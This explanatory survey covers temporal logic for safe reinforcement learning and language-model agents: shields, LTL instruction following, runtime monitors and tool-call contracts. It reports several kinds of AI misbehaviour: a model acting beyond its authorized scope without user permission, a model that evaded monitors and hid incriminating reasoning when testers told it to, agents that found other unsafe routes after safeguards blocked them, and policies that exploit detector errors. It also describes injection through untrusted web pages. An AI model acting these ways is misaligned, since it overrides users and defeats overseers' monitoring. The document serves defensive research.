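In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) tested whether well-trained agents learn sensible safety rules by themselves, using about 30 Atari games. They wrote 43 safety properties, such as "do not overheat the gun" and "do not lose a life", and checked them on seven agents trained with five of the leading algorithms of the time. A program evaluated the properties from the life counter, the score and the pixels on the screen.

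The games are deterministic once started, so the researchers varied only the number of idle steps at the start, using 30 different values. They counted an agent as satisfying a property if none of its 30 runs violated it. This checks those 30 starts completely, but it does not cover versions of the games that repeat actions at random.

Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 (24%) passed. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, and all seven satisfied only four. Three of those four were necessary to reach even a tenth of a human's score. Safety and reward were correlated (r = 0.69), but the agents did not learn every easy rule from reward. Every agent overheated the gun in *Assault*, although an agent can prevent this by not firing.

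The 24% figure depends on which properties the researchers chose, a choice they call highly subjective. One property requires a strike with every throw in *Bowling*, which few people would call a safety rule. The agents also learned only from the score, so the result does not apply to agents trained on the properties themselves.

Nobody had a model of the Atari games from which to compute a full shield, so Giacobbe and colleagues used the game emulator. Before each action, their shield simulates the next few steps and picks the action the agent ranks highest among those that can be continued safely for that long. If there are none, the shield allows the agent's original choice. With 18 actions and a horizon of five steps, there are up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, paths to search. In practice the agent's own plan is usually safe, and the shield searches further only when it is not.

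With a horizon of five steps, the two shielded agents satisfied all the properties that depend only on recent actions, without retraining. But one agent still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and the other violated 21. To avoid missing all the pins in *Bowling*, for example, the shield would have to look hundreds of frames ahead. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a shield that looked only one step ahead would let the delivery robot onto the ramp. The method also relies on rewinding an emulator, and events in a hospital cannot be rewound.

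Researchers have since built shields for probabilistic environments, black-box environments and LTL formulas extended with arithmetic. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) continues this work.

### Formulas as instructions

The shielded robot still learns its task from rewards, and the methods of the previous section train a new policy for every formula. A hospital that changes its robot's tasks daily would prefer a single policy that takes the formula as an input. Such a policy trains on random formulas and then has to satisfy formulas it has never seen.

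The main design choice is how to present a formula to a neural network. An early system, LTL2Action (2021), gave the network the formula's syntax tree and used progression to rewrite the formula after every step. The network then had to learn what the temporal operators mean. Later systems translate the formula into an automaton, which handles the timing, so the network only has to reach the next automaton state. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) takes this approach.

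1. It builds a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and finds a path through it that leads to acceptance.
2. It describes each step of the path by two Boolean formulas, one to make true and one to avoid. Here the first pair is "reach *east*, avoid *ward*" and the second is "reach *west*, avoid nothing".
3. A graph neural network turns each Boolean formula into a list of numbers by passing information from the propositions up to the top of the formula's syntax tree.
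4. A recurrent network reads these lists in order and summarizes the whole path.
5. The policy network receives the summary together with the robot's observations and chooses an action.

The method computes a new path whenever the automaton changes state. If several paths lead to acceptance, it takes the one for which the trained network estimates the highest reward.

The Boolean formulas help when several propositions can be true at once. DeepLTL, an earlier system by Jackermeier and Abate, treats every combination of true propositions as a separate goal. With Boolean formulas, a policy that has learned to reach *a* and to reach *b* can use both skills to reach *a* ∧ *b*.

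Giuri and colleagues tested this on a chessboard where the agent moves a white king. The proposition *rook* is true on every square that the black rook occupies or attacks, and the propositions for the other pieces are defined the same way. The table gives average success rates over five training runs for six of their ten groups of tasks.

| Task | Example | DeepLTL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
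| Visit in order | F((rook ∧ queen) ∧ F bishop) | 99% | 99% |
| Avoid three pieces on the way | ¬(bishop ∨ knight ∨ pawn) U (rook ∧ queen) | 69% | 83% |
| Avoid all pieces on the way | ¬(bishop ∨ rook ∨ knight ∨ pawn ∨ queen) U (queen ∧ pawn) | 67% | 74% |
| Keep returning | GF knight ∧ GF queen | 96% | 93% |
| Stay for good | FG queen | 40% | 86% |
| Stay where a combination holds | FG(rook ∧ queen) | 36% | 77% |

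Results on FG tasks varied widely between training runs, which the averages do not show. For DeepLTL on the simpler FG tasks, the standard deviation was 49 percentage points, as it would be if two of the five runs always succeeded and three always failed. The new method's standard deviation was 28 points. A single training run for such tasks may therefore produce a useless policy.

### Where generalization breaks down

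Developers had tested most methods only in environments they chose themselves. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods in a common set of 19 simulated environments. These include a grid of letters, a floor with colored zones for wheeled and four-legged robots, and a robot arm that must reach some regions and avoid others. Every method trained for 15 million steps.

The table shows success rates on tasks that can be completed in finite time. The first number in each cell is for formulas from the training distribution, and the second is for unfamiliar formulas, most of which chain more goals together.

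| Method | What the network receives | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | syntax tree of the remaining formula | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals found by searching the automaton | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| DeepLTL | sequence of subgoals | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| RAD-embeddings | numerical summary of a finite automaton | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
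| GenZ-LTL | current subgoal only | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

GenZ-LTL probably generalizes best because it breaks a long formula into a series of short problems that all resemble its training tasks. However, Giuri and colleagues point out that a policy which completes subgoals one at a time can choose poor routes, for example by entering the east wing through the nearest door when another door is closer to the west wing, where it must go next. Guo and colleagues found that every method took longer routes than necessary. They also developed GenZ-LTL, so its lead still needs an independent test.

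Performance fell in several other conditions:

- **Longer sequences.** When the number of letters to visit in order rose from 2 to 10, the success rates of LTL2Action, DeepLTL and RAD-embeddings dropped steadily.
- **More things to avoid.** Violations rose sharply for most methods. GenZ-LTL, which treats avoidance as a hard constraint, kept them low but completed fewer tasks.
- **Harder bodies and senses.** Success rates fell when a four-legged robot replaced a wheeled one, when camera images replaced distance readings, and when the zones moved.
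- **Several robots.** When policies trained for one robot controlled a team, GenZ-LTL completed 69% to 80% of tasks and the other two methods tested 44% to 63%.

Tasks without an end are harder to score because no finite run can show that GF dock holds. Guo and colleagues counted how often each run visited an accepting state of the automaton and how often it broke a prohibition such as G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta). On recurrence tasks in the letter grid, GCRL-LTL broke the prohibition in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. A policy can also have a low violation rate because it does little. When the arm had to reach a region and stay there, GenZ-LTL never broke the prohibition, but it averaged only one visit to an accepting state per run, while an arm that stayed in the region would have made one at every step.

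Four of the five methods in the benchmark depend on an automaton, which can be enormous for a long formula. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, replace the automaton with a second network that reads the run so far and predicts whether it will eventually satisfy the requirement. The policy uses this network's internal features as its memory. They report that this method outperforms automaton-based methods on LTL tasks and also succeeds on requirements that involve unlimited counting, like the rule about infusion pumps, which no finite automaton can check.

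The proof that the features can replace the automaton assumes that the chance of success under the policy that generates the training runs differs clearly between automaton states. This assumption fails early in training if the robot almost never succeeds, because the chance is then close to zero in every state.

### Formulas with and without evidence

The best-supported use of temporal logic with neural policies is enforcing safety properties with a shield. The safety guarantee is proved for neural networks of any size, but it depends on a sound model of the environment. Experiments have confirmed it only in small simulated worlds.

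The strongest evidence about trained policies concerns guarantee properties. All the finite tasks on the chessboard and in SpecRLBench are of this kind, since they consist of goals to reach, often in order and while avoiding certain places. In SpecRLBench, the best method satisfied 94% to 100% of the unfamiliar finite tasks with a single robot. On the chessboard, the best success rate ranged from 74% to 99%, depending on the group of tasks. These are measured averages, and the limits on learning from samples imply that they do not carry over to a building in which some rare event matters.

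The evidence is weaker for response, recurrence and persistence. Only three methods in SpecRLBench attempted them, the scores come from runs of limited length, and the results on the chessboard vary widely between training runs.

Neither set of experiments includes conditional requirements such as F ward → F deliver, fairness assumptions such as GF lift → GF deliver, or formulas with X, the operator needed to express deadlines in LTL. Almost all their propositions are about the agent's own location, so a policy can make them true by moving, whereas *permit* and *call* depend on other people. The experiments therefore do not show whether a trained policy would wait in the corridor for a permission that may never come, as ¬ward W permit requires.

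## Requirements about objects, quantities and meanings, 2018 to 2026

A program can read a robot's exact position from a simulator, so it can evaluate a proposition such as *east* without error. Many requirements on learned systems have a simple temporal pattern, such as G ¬p or G(p → F q), but p and q are hard to define or evaluate. They may refer to objects that nobody can list in advance, to quantities, or to words whose meaning people dispute.

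### Every file that an agent opens

Suppose a coding agent must close every file it opens. If *open* means "the agent opens some file", the formula G(open → F close) is too weak. Closing one file satisfies it for ten openings, as with deliveries and calls. The obvious repair is a pair of propositions for each file:

G(open₁ → F close₁) ∧ G(open₂ → F close₂) ∧ … ∧ G(openₙ → F closeₙ).

A deterministic automaton that checks this conjunction on completed runs needs a state for every set of files that may be open. With n files, that is 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten files and over a billion for thirty. A monitor avoids this growth by running n small automata in parallel, using one bit of memory per file. Synthesis cannot avoid it as easily, because the controller must satisfy all the automata at once.

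The method fails when the agent creates files during the run, since nobody can write propositions for files that do not exist yet. If at most k files are open at once, the labelling function can assign each newly opened file to one of k slots and reuse the slot after the file closes. The function then has to record which file is in which slot, so it does some of the checking instead of the formula.

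A model checker can also check that an agent closes every file it opens by picking one arbitrary file at the start of the run and following only that file, which takes two propositions. If the agent can leave some file open, the search finds a run in which the checker picked that file. This works because the rule concerns one file at a time. To check a rule that no two open files may belong to the same customer, the checker must follow a pair of files.

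### Variables that range over objects

*First-order temporal logic* adds variables for objects to the temporal operators. The file rule becomes

G ∀f (open(f) → F close(f)).

The order of quantifiers and temporal operators changes what a formula requires. If closed(f) means that file f is closed at the current moment, F ∀f closed(f) requires a moment at which all files are closed, while ∀f F closed(f) only requires each file to be closed at some moment. An agent that switches between two log files and always keeps one of them open satisfies the second formula but violates the first.

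A program can easily check the file rule on a recorded run by keeping a list of open files. Reasoning about all possible runs is much harder. For example, no algorithm can determine in general whether a list of requirements in first-order temporal logic contradicts itself. First-order logic is undecidable even without time, but comparing data between steps also causes undecidability by itself, even if the data are only whole numbers.

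To see why, write ○x for the value of x at the next step, and consider a simple machine with two counters, x and y, and a numbered list of instructions. The instruction "at line 3, add 1 to x and go to line 4" becomes the following formula, which has to hold at every position except the last:

line = 3 → (○x = x + 1 ∧ ○y = y ∧ ○line = 4).

One such formula for each instruction, together with the starting values and F(line = halt), describes a complete computation, so some finite trace satisfies them all exactly when the machine halts. Machines with two counters can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide whether such formulas are satisfiable, because it would also solve the halting problem. Chodil and Kučera's proof for PCTL uses the same kind of machine.

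In 2022, Luca Geatti, Alessandro Gianola and Nicola Gigante introduced *LTLf modulo theories* (LTLfMT), a version for finite traces. It replaces atomic propositions with first-order formulas over a *theory*, which fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and <. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) explains that LTLfMT is undecidable in general, but semi-decidable if the underlying theory is decidable. In that case, a program that tries traces of length 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a satisfying trace if one exists, but may search forever if none does.

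### Rewards from first-order formulas

Olivieri and colleagues wanted to derive rewards for reinforcement learning from such formulas. They criticize the usual labelling functions as black boxes that someone has to program by hand for each task. In their example, a warehouse robot has to reach a particular object that is not too heavy:

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = H123 ∧ weight < 10.

An LTLfMT specification includes the distance, the identifier and the weight limit, whereas LTLf would represent this whole condition as a single proposition and leave those details to code.

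To make the logic tractable, Olivieri and colleagues removed ○, so each first-order formula refers only to the current state. Translating a formula into an automaton then takes three steps.

1. Replace each first-order condition with a new proposition, which gives an ordinary LTLf formula.
2. Build the deterministic automaton for that formula and combine it with the environment, as in the product construction.
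3. At every step, let a solver for the theory compute which conditions are true in the current state. The solver takes the place of the labelling function.

Step 1 treats the propositions as independent even when the conditions they stand for are related. For example, the contradictory formula G(x < 3) ∧ F(x > 5) becomes G p ∧ F q, which is satisfiable. This is harmless during training because the solver never makes p and q true together. An engineer who wants to find contradictions in advance first has to exclude the impossible combinations of propositions.

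The restriction also affects the file rule, because LTLfMT does not allow temporal operators inside the scope of a quantifier. On a completed run, however, every opened file has been closed if and only if no file is open at the end. If the state includes the operating system's table of open files, the rule becomes F(last ∧ ¬∃f isopen(f)), which the restricted logic can express.

In their experiments, Olivieri and colleagues used arithmetic over the real numbers and a simulated car in an empty parking lot. In a typical task, the car has to reach point A and then point B while staying inside a permitted strip. The learner receives a reward only when it satisfies the whole formula, which an untrained learner almost never does. They compared plain reinforcement learning with two techniques that add artificial experience.

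- *Counterfactual experience* copies each recorded step once for every state of the automaton, as if the car had already reached a different stage of the task.
- *Hindsight experience replay* treats the place where the car ended up as if it had been the goal, so that failed attempts also provide rewards.

Each method ran 20 times on four tasks. Plain learning fell behind on most tasks and never solved the hardest ones. Combining both techniques did best or nearly best on every task, and on the hardest it was the only method that learned a successful policy.

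These results support the combination as a way to learn from rare rewards. They provide little evidence about the specification language, because all the methods used the same formulas, and a hand-written labelling function that computed the same distances would have produced the same rewards. First-order conditions also don't prevent temporal mistakes. The example formula contains the familiar ordered-visit mistake of allowing the car to pass B on its way to A.

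### Rates over a sliding window

Suppose the delivery robot has a detector that stops the robot when a person is in its way. The hospital allows at most five false alarms in any 100 consecutive steps. The most direct LTL formula forbids, at every step, a false alarm now and five more within the next 99 steps. There are about 72 million ways to place those five later alarms among the 99 steps.

A recursive definition is much shorter. Let φ(w, k) mean "at most k false alarms in the next w positions, starting with this one":

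φ(w, k) = (alarm ∧ X φ(w − 1, k − 1)) ∨ (¬alarm ∧ X φ(w − 1, k)),

where φ(0, k) is true for k ≥ 0 and φ(w, −1) is false. The requirement is G φ(100, 5). It has only about 600 different subformulas, one for each pair of values, as long as the tool stores repeated parts once.

The automaton is still large because its states must record when the recent alarms came, not just how many there were. The smallest deterministic automaton for "at most k in any w steps" has one state for each way of choosing k positions out of w, plus one for a violation.

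| Window | Alarms allowed | Subformulas | States of the smallest deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 101 |
| 100 | 5 | 600 | 75,287,521 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11,000 | about 2.6 × 10²³ |

As with the infusion pumps, counting is easier outside the formula. A monitor only has to store the times of the last five alarms and check, at each new one, whether the oldest lies within the last 99 steps. The formula then shrinks to G ¬too_many. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) handles quantities for software agents similarly. Its monitor keeps counters, for instance of tool calls or tokens consumed, and compares them with fixed limits at each event, so the temporal logic stays propositional. Neither monitor helps with synthesis, because the counters become part of the synthesis game.

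Engineers can reduce the number of states by dividing the run into fixed blocks of 100 steps and resetting the count after each block. An automaton for this needs about 600 states, but it would accept ten alarms in ten steps if a block ended after the fifth.

This kind of rate limit also works poorly for random detectors. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step averages one alarm in 100 steps, far below the limit. The probability of six or more alarms in a given block of 100 steps is only about 0.0005, but a run of a million steps contains 10,000 such blocks, so the detector breaks the rule somewhere in more than 99% of these runs. If the hospital cares about the average, it needs a requirement on the probability of whole runs.

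### Staying within the authorized scope

To count false alarms, someone must judge which alarms were false, and for some requirements that judgment is nearly all of the difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had problems with "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use external tools when this could be unsafe. Nearly two months later, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

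The temporal formula for staying within scope is G ¬outside_scope, a safety property with a two-state automaton. A shield could enforce it if the truth value of outside_scope were available. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent traces the failure to a configuration file that other teams also use. Whether editing that file is outside scope depends on what the user meant, what the other teams would accept and how easy the change is to undo.

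An engineer can replace the proposition with something a program can check, but each replacement changes the requirement.

- **A list of permitted folders.** The agent may edit only files in the project's own folder. This blocks the necessary repair to the shared file and still lets the agent "fix" the test by deleting it.
- **Permission for anything unusual.** The agent must ask before any action that is not on a list. This is a precedence formula like ¬ward W permit. If the list is short, the agent interrupts the user constantly, and if it is long, someone has to decide in advance which actions belong on it.
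- **A second model as judge.** A language model labels every step as inside or outside the scope. This covers cases nobody foresaw, but the label has no definition apart from the judge's behavior, which can change from one query to the next.

In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task runs into obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A formula such as G ¬outside_scope ∧ F done can forbid leaving scope and require finishing the task, but it cannot determine where the line between overreach and laziness falls.

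### How labelling errors build up

A detector may misjudge whether a proposition is true even when the proposition's meaning is clear. If it mislabels each step independently with probability 1%, whether the proposition is true or false, the probability of at least one error in 500 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.993. A formula that holds of the labels may therefore fail in the world, and the consequences depend on the formula.

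- **G ¬outside_scope.** If the agent never leaves its scope, a single false label is enough to make the formula false. An innocent run of 500 steps therefore fails with probability 0.993.
- **F deliver.** If the robot never delivers anything, a single false label is enough to make the formula true. An idle robot therefore passes with the same probability.

Suppose one run in 100 contains a step outside the scope. Of 10,000 runs, the detector flags all or nearly all of the 100 bad ones and about 9,835 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 1% of the flagged runs contain a real violation. If the error rate falls to 0.01% per step, the detector flags about 480 good runs, and roughly one flagged run in six contains a real violation.

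If each label is wrong with probability at most ε, some label in a run of n steps is wrong with probability at most nε, even if the errors are not independent. Therefore, if the labels satisfy a formula with probability p, the real run satisfies it with probability at least p − nε. For 500 steps and ε = 0.0001, the real run's probability is at most 0.05 lower than p. For 500 steps and ε = 0.01, nε is 5, so the bound is useless.

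Real errors usually come in clusters. A detector that mistakes a shadow for an open door will probably do so in every frame, so averaging many frames doesn't help. Training can make this worse, because a policy rewarded for satisfying a formula over labels is also rewarded for finding places where the detector is wrong.

The number of times a monitor flags an AI model depends on how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The card also reports that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning and that it sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. Some of the drop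 in flags could therefore come from missed cases, although the evasion tests were adversarial and the simulation apparently was not. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Specifying the system, the evidence or the procedure

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the properties that people had written for neural networks. One common property is robustness, which requires that a small change to an image leave its classification the same. A robust network can still misclassify images, and nobody has a formula that defines what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Seshia and colleagues propose considering the network in the context of the system that contains it. Engineers can state a requirement for a car, such as keeping a minimum distance from every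 pedestrian, even though they cannot formally define the correct output of its camera network.

This works well in a simulator, where the true distances are known because the simulator places the pedestrians. On the road, a monitor for the same formula again depends on a detector. For the coding agent, system-level requirements might be that customer records never leave the company's network or that the production database stays unchanged. These cover some of the harm that people fear from an agent acting outside its scope, but they do not define "scope".

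Other researchers represent the uncertainty in the logic itself. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and Ashish Kapoor proposed a temporal logic whose atomic statements are true when a condition on the system holds with at least a given probability. An example is "with probability at least 0.99, the robot is outside the ward". The designer has to choose a threshold for each step, and the small chances of error allowed at each step can still add up over a long run.

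A monitor can also track the probability of each automaton state, but it must not treat repeated observations of the same thing as independent evidence. Suppose the robot sees a blurred light that signals permission with probability 0.1. If it looks ten times and updates its belief in O permit as though the looks were independent, it arrives at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 0.65, when the correct value is still 0.1. To avoid this mistake, Andrew Li, Sheila McIlraith and others proposed in 2024 to train a model that predicts the automaton state from the whole history of observations.

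Probabilities help only if there is a fact to be uncertain about. Suppose that on 5% of steps, two careful reviewers disagree about whether the agent was outside its scope. Under any standard, exactly one of them is wrong at each of these steps, so their error rates total at least 5%. Nobody can use their labels to calibrate a detector for *outside_scope* to one error in 10,000 steps.

Professions with similar problems often regulate procedure. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey formal methods for fact-checking, where organizations rate claims on their own scales and have no agreed way to convert between them. Four of the five commitments in the profession's code of principles constrain how fact-checkers work, not which verdicts they reach. Kekatos and colleagues observe that such a code has the structure of a specification.

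For the coding agent, a rule of this kind could be G(edit_shared → O approve), where *edit_shared* is true when the agent changes a file on a list of shared files, and *approve* is true when the user has clicked a button for that task. A program can evaluate both without a judge. The formula establishes who had the opportunity to refuse, but it does not guarantee that the edit was within scope, since the user may click without reading.

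## Temporal logic for language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Rules such as G(edit_shared → O approve) fit language-model agents well because these agents act through *tool calls*. In a tool call, the model names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model. The log of messages and calls is a finite trace, and a program can check many propositions about it without a detector, such as whether the agent called the payment tool.

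Whoever writes the specification still has to decide what counts as one position. In the contracts of Xiao and colleagues, each agent action is a position, and the result of a call belongs to the same position as the call. X φ therefore means that φ is true at the agent's next action, however long the tool takes to return a result.

### Rules about order

The formula G(pay → O approve) forbids any payment without an earlier approval. A filter that looks at one call at a time cannot enforce it, because whether a payment is allowed depends on the calls before it. Xiao and colleagues tested their monitor on four violations in which each call is legitimate on its own, such as a refund before the required policy check and a third transfer when the limit is two, and it caught all four.

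Another of the four rules required an agent to get a new confirmation before sending anything after it reads untrusted content. Their formula amounts to ¬send W confirm, which does not mention reading. An agent that gets a confirmation at the start can therefore read a malicious web page and then send anything without a new confirmation. G(read → N(¬send W confirm)) would require a new confirmation after each reading. It needs the weak next operator, N, because a run may end with a reading.

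O approve has a similar gap, because one approval satisfies it forever. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies agents that act on approvals that have since become invalid. It requires the evidence for an action to come earlier, to still be fresh, to belong to the same action and to be valid when the effect becomes permanent. O approve covers only the first requirement. Two other past formulas cover more, as a run with three payments shows.

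| Position | Event | O approve | ¬revoke S approve | Y(¬pay S approve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve | true | true | false |
| 1 | pay | true | true | true |
| 2 | pay | true | true | false |
| 3 | revoke | true | false | false |
| 4 | pay | true | false | false |

If O approve is the condition for paying, all three payments are legal. The formula ¬revoke S approve ("there has been an approval, and no revocation since") rules out the payment at position 4. Y(¬pay S approve) lets each approval cover one payment, so it allows only the payment at position 1. None of the three formulas requires the user to have approved the particular amount being paid, because checking this would mean comparing values from two calls.

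### Past operators, first-order formulas and contracts

Researchers have written such rules in different logics. The three formulas in the middle column are equivalent if every position holds a single call, but each notation makes a different kind of additional rule easy to write.

| Notation | No payment without earlier approval | A further rule |
|---|---|---|
| Past-time LTL | G(pay → O approve) | Each payment uses up an approval: G(pay → Y(¬pay S approve)) |
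| First-order logic | ∀x(pay(x) → ∃y(y < x ∧ approve(y))) | The amounts match: add amount(y) = amount(x) |
| LTLf | ¬pay W approve | A confirmation follows every refund: G(refund → F confirm) |

In July 2026, Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled presented TemporalGuard. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using a past-time temporal logic to enforce constraints on a conversation up to the current point. Past formulas suit this task because the monitor can evaluate them when the agent proposes a call, without waiting for later events. But a monitor that checks only the past cannot make an agent send a confirmation after a refund.

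*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which translates its rules into first-order logic. Under one rule, before a shop's customer-service agent reads the details of an order, it must have successfully looked up a user by email, and that user must own the order. The ownership condition links the result of one call to the argument of another, which requires variables over objects. Agent-C only has to check such a rule on the recorded trace plus one proposed call, not on all possible runs. It uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a first-order formula.

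If a proposed call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate a different one. With open-weight models, it can regenerate a single argument. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C resamples at a coarser level. An agent complies if its trace satisfies the specification at every step, which makes every specification a safety property.

On τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service tasks, Agent-C raised the conformance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 77.4% to 100% and of GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100%. A gate that lets only compliant calls through should reach 100%, so this result mainly confirms that the checker works. Utility is more informative, because Kamath and colleagues count a task only if the agent completes it while complying with the policy. It rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6%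 for GPT-5. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, it rose from 25.5% to 53.3% on the retail tasks, so the agent still failed almost half of them.

Xiao and colleagues write contracts that pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent, both expressed in LTLf. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, and the guarantee that refunds stay within the authorized limit. During a run, the monitor rejects any event that would make either formula permanently false. An agent therefore cannot avoid its guarantee by making the assumption false, as the robot did by parking against the door.

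LTLf also lets these contracts require later actions. After a refund, G(refund → F confirm) is pending. When the session is about to end, the monitor reminds the agent of every pending obligation, and the contract fails if the agent still does not act. This is fair if the agent chose to stop, but harsh if a step limit cut the run short.

Xiao and colleagues tested the contracts on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

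| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

These results favor the contracts, but SOPBench supplies its procedures as explicit graphs of conditions, which the researchers compiled into formulas. Most organizations have their procedures only in prose.

### Checking a plan before the agent acts

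Some agents write their whole plan as a short program before they act. Nikolaou and colleagues turn this program into a finite-state model and check it against CTL formulas with the model checker nuXmv. The formulas can also express liveness requirements. For example, a plan that opens an incident ticket and never resolves or escalates it violates AG(create → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)). The model checker returns the path that violates the formula, and the language model rewrites the plan.

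Nikolaou and colleagues model every "if" and every loop as a free choice, so the model contains paths that the real program may never take. This is harmless for formulas about all paths but not for formulas with E. One of their templates, AG(check → EF update), requires that the agent can still change a password after checking the account for suspicious payments. A plan satisfies this formula even if it changes the password only under a condition that can never be true. Nikolaou and colleagues say that linear logic would have been enough for their examples, but this template has no LTL equivalent, for the same reason as AG EF dock.

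The templates, which include precedence, response and absence, resemble those in the catalog of Dwyer and colleagues. When a language model only filled in templates, all 182 of its formulas were well formed and used existing tool names. When GPT-4.1 nano wrote CTL directly, only 182 of 655 formulas were valid. Valid formulas can still be wrong, and the extracted requirements named exactly the actions that the task called for in 85 of 97 tasks.

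### What a monitor can observe

Monitors often receive only part of an agent's log. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, October 2026) presents AgenticRV, which connects several monitors to one agent and gives each its own filtered view. Ferrando proves that a monitor can give an exact answer to a question about the run if and only if the answer is the same for any two histories that look the same to that monitor.

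Suppose a monitor records *approve* and *pay* but not which invoice they concern. In one history, the user approves invoice 1 and the agent pays it. In another, the user approves invoice 1 and the agent pays invoice 2. The monitor records *approve*, *pay* in both cases, so no formula over these two propositions can allow the first payment and forbid the second. The monitor can reject both, but then it blocks a legitimate payment. In the terms of epistemic logic, the monitor does not know whether the payment is approved. A statement by the agent that the user approved the payment does not help, because Ferrando does not count the model's own statements as evidence of approval.

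Filtering also changes the meaning of deadlines. Consider the rule that a payment needs an approval within the previous six steps.

1. The user approves a payment.
2. The agent makes eight diagnostic calls.
3. The agent pays, nine steps after the approval, and so breaks the rule.
4. If the filter drops the diagnostic calls, the approval comes one step before the payment, and the monitor reports no violation.

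The formula G(pay → O approve) has the same truth value with and without the diagnostic calls, because it refers only to the order of events. Rules with X are the most easily affected by extra calls. For example, one rule from Nikolaou and colleagues, AG(scan → AX ¬isolate), forbids an agent to isolate a computer from the network immediately after scanning an attachment. A plan can satisfy this rule by making any harmless call between the scan and the isolation.

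Attempted and completed actions also need separate propositions. Let *try* be true when the agent requests a payment and *pay* when the payment goes through. Suppose the agent requests a payment too early, a gate blocks it, the user then approves the payment, and the agent requests it again.

| Position | Event | G(try → O approve) so far | G(pay → O approve) so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | try (blocked) | violated | not violated |
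| 1 | approve | violated | not violated |
| 2 | try (allowed) | violated | not violated |
| 3 | pay | violated | not violated |

The formula about attempts has a bad prefix at position 0, so it stays false for the rest of the run. A gate that blocks calls whenever this formula is false would also refuse the legitimate request at position 2. Ferrando recommends a gate that checks whether the current request is permitted, given what has happened so far. Here it would check whether O approve is true now. The formula about attempts remains useful as a record for auditors. Resetting the monitor after each blocked call is a poor solution because it would also erase the monitor's record of approvals and revocations.

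Ferrando proves that every completed action follows the rules if all actions pass through such a gate one at a time and the gate's blocks take effect. If an agent instead sends two payment requests at once, and each approval covers one payment, the gate may check both requests before either payment is complete and allow both on the same approval.

### Safe runs and finished tasks

A gate can enforce G ¬unsafe, but users also want the agent to finish its task, so their specification is closer to G ¬unsafe ∧ F done. An agent that gives up after its first blocked call satisfies only the first part. The safe success rate of Dantas and colleagues counts only tasks on which the agent satisfies both.

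A systematic review from August 2026 covers 38 studies and defines a plan as safe if its finite trace satisfies the safety formula under LTLf. In one of the studies, which used τ-bench, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes and in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

- **Repeated attempts.** If a safeguard misses 6% of unsafe actions independently, it stops all of ten attempts with probability 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. An agent that tries a new route after every block makes many attempts.
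- **Dead ends.** An agent may cancel a customer's flight, which is allowed, and then find that the new booking needs an approval it cannot get. It has broken no rule, but it can no longer finish the task safely. Preventing this requires a gate that looks ahead, as a shield does, and so a model of what the tools can do.

Less than 5% is not a general limit. Agent-C reached a utility of 75.2% on τ-bench, perhaps because it makes the model generate a compliant alternative instead of only refusing the call, though the models and rules may also have differed. Dantas and colleagues note that their finding rests on a single study and needs replication. They graded the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, a scheme from medicine, and gave seven of the review's nine main claims the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

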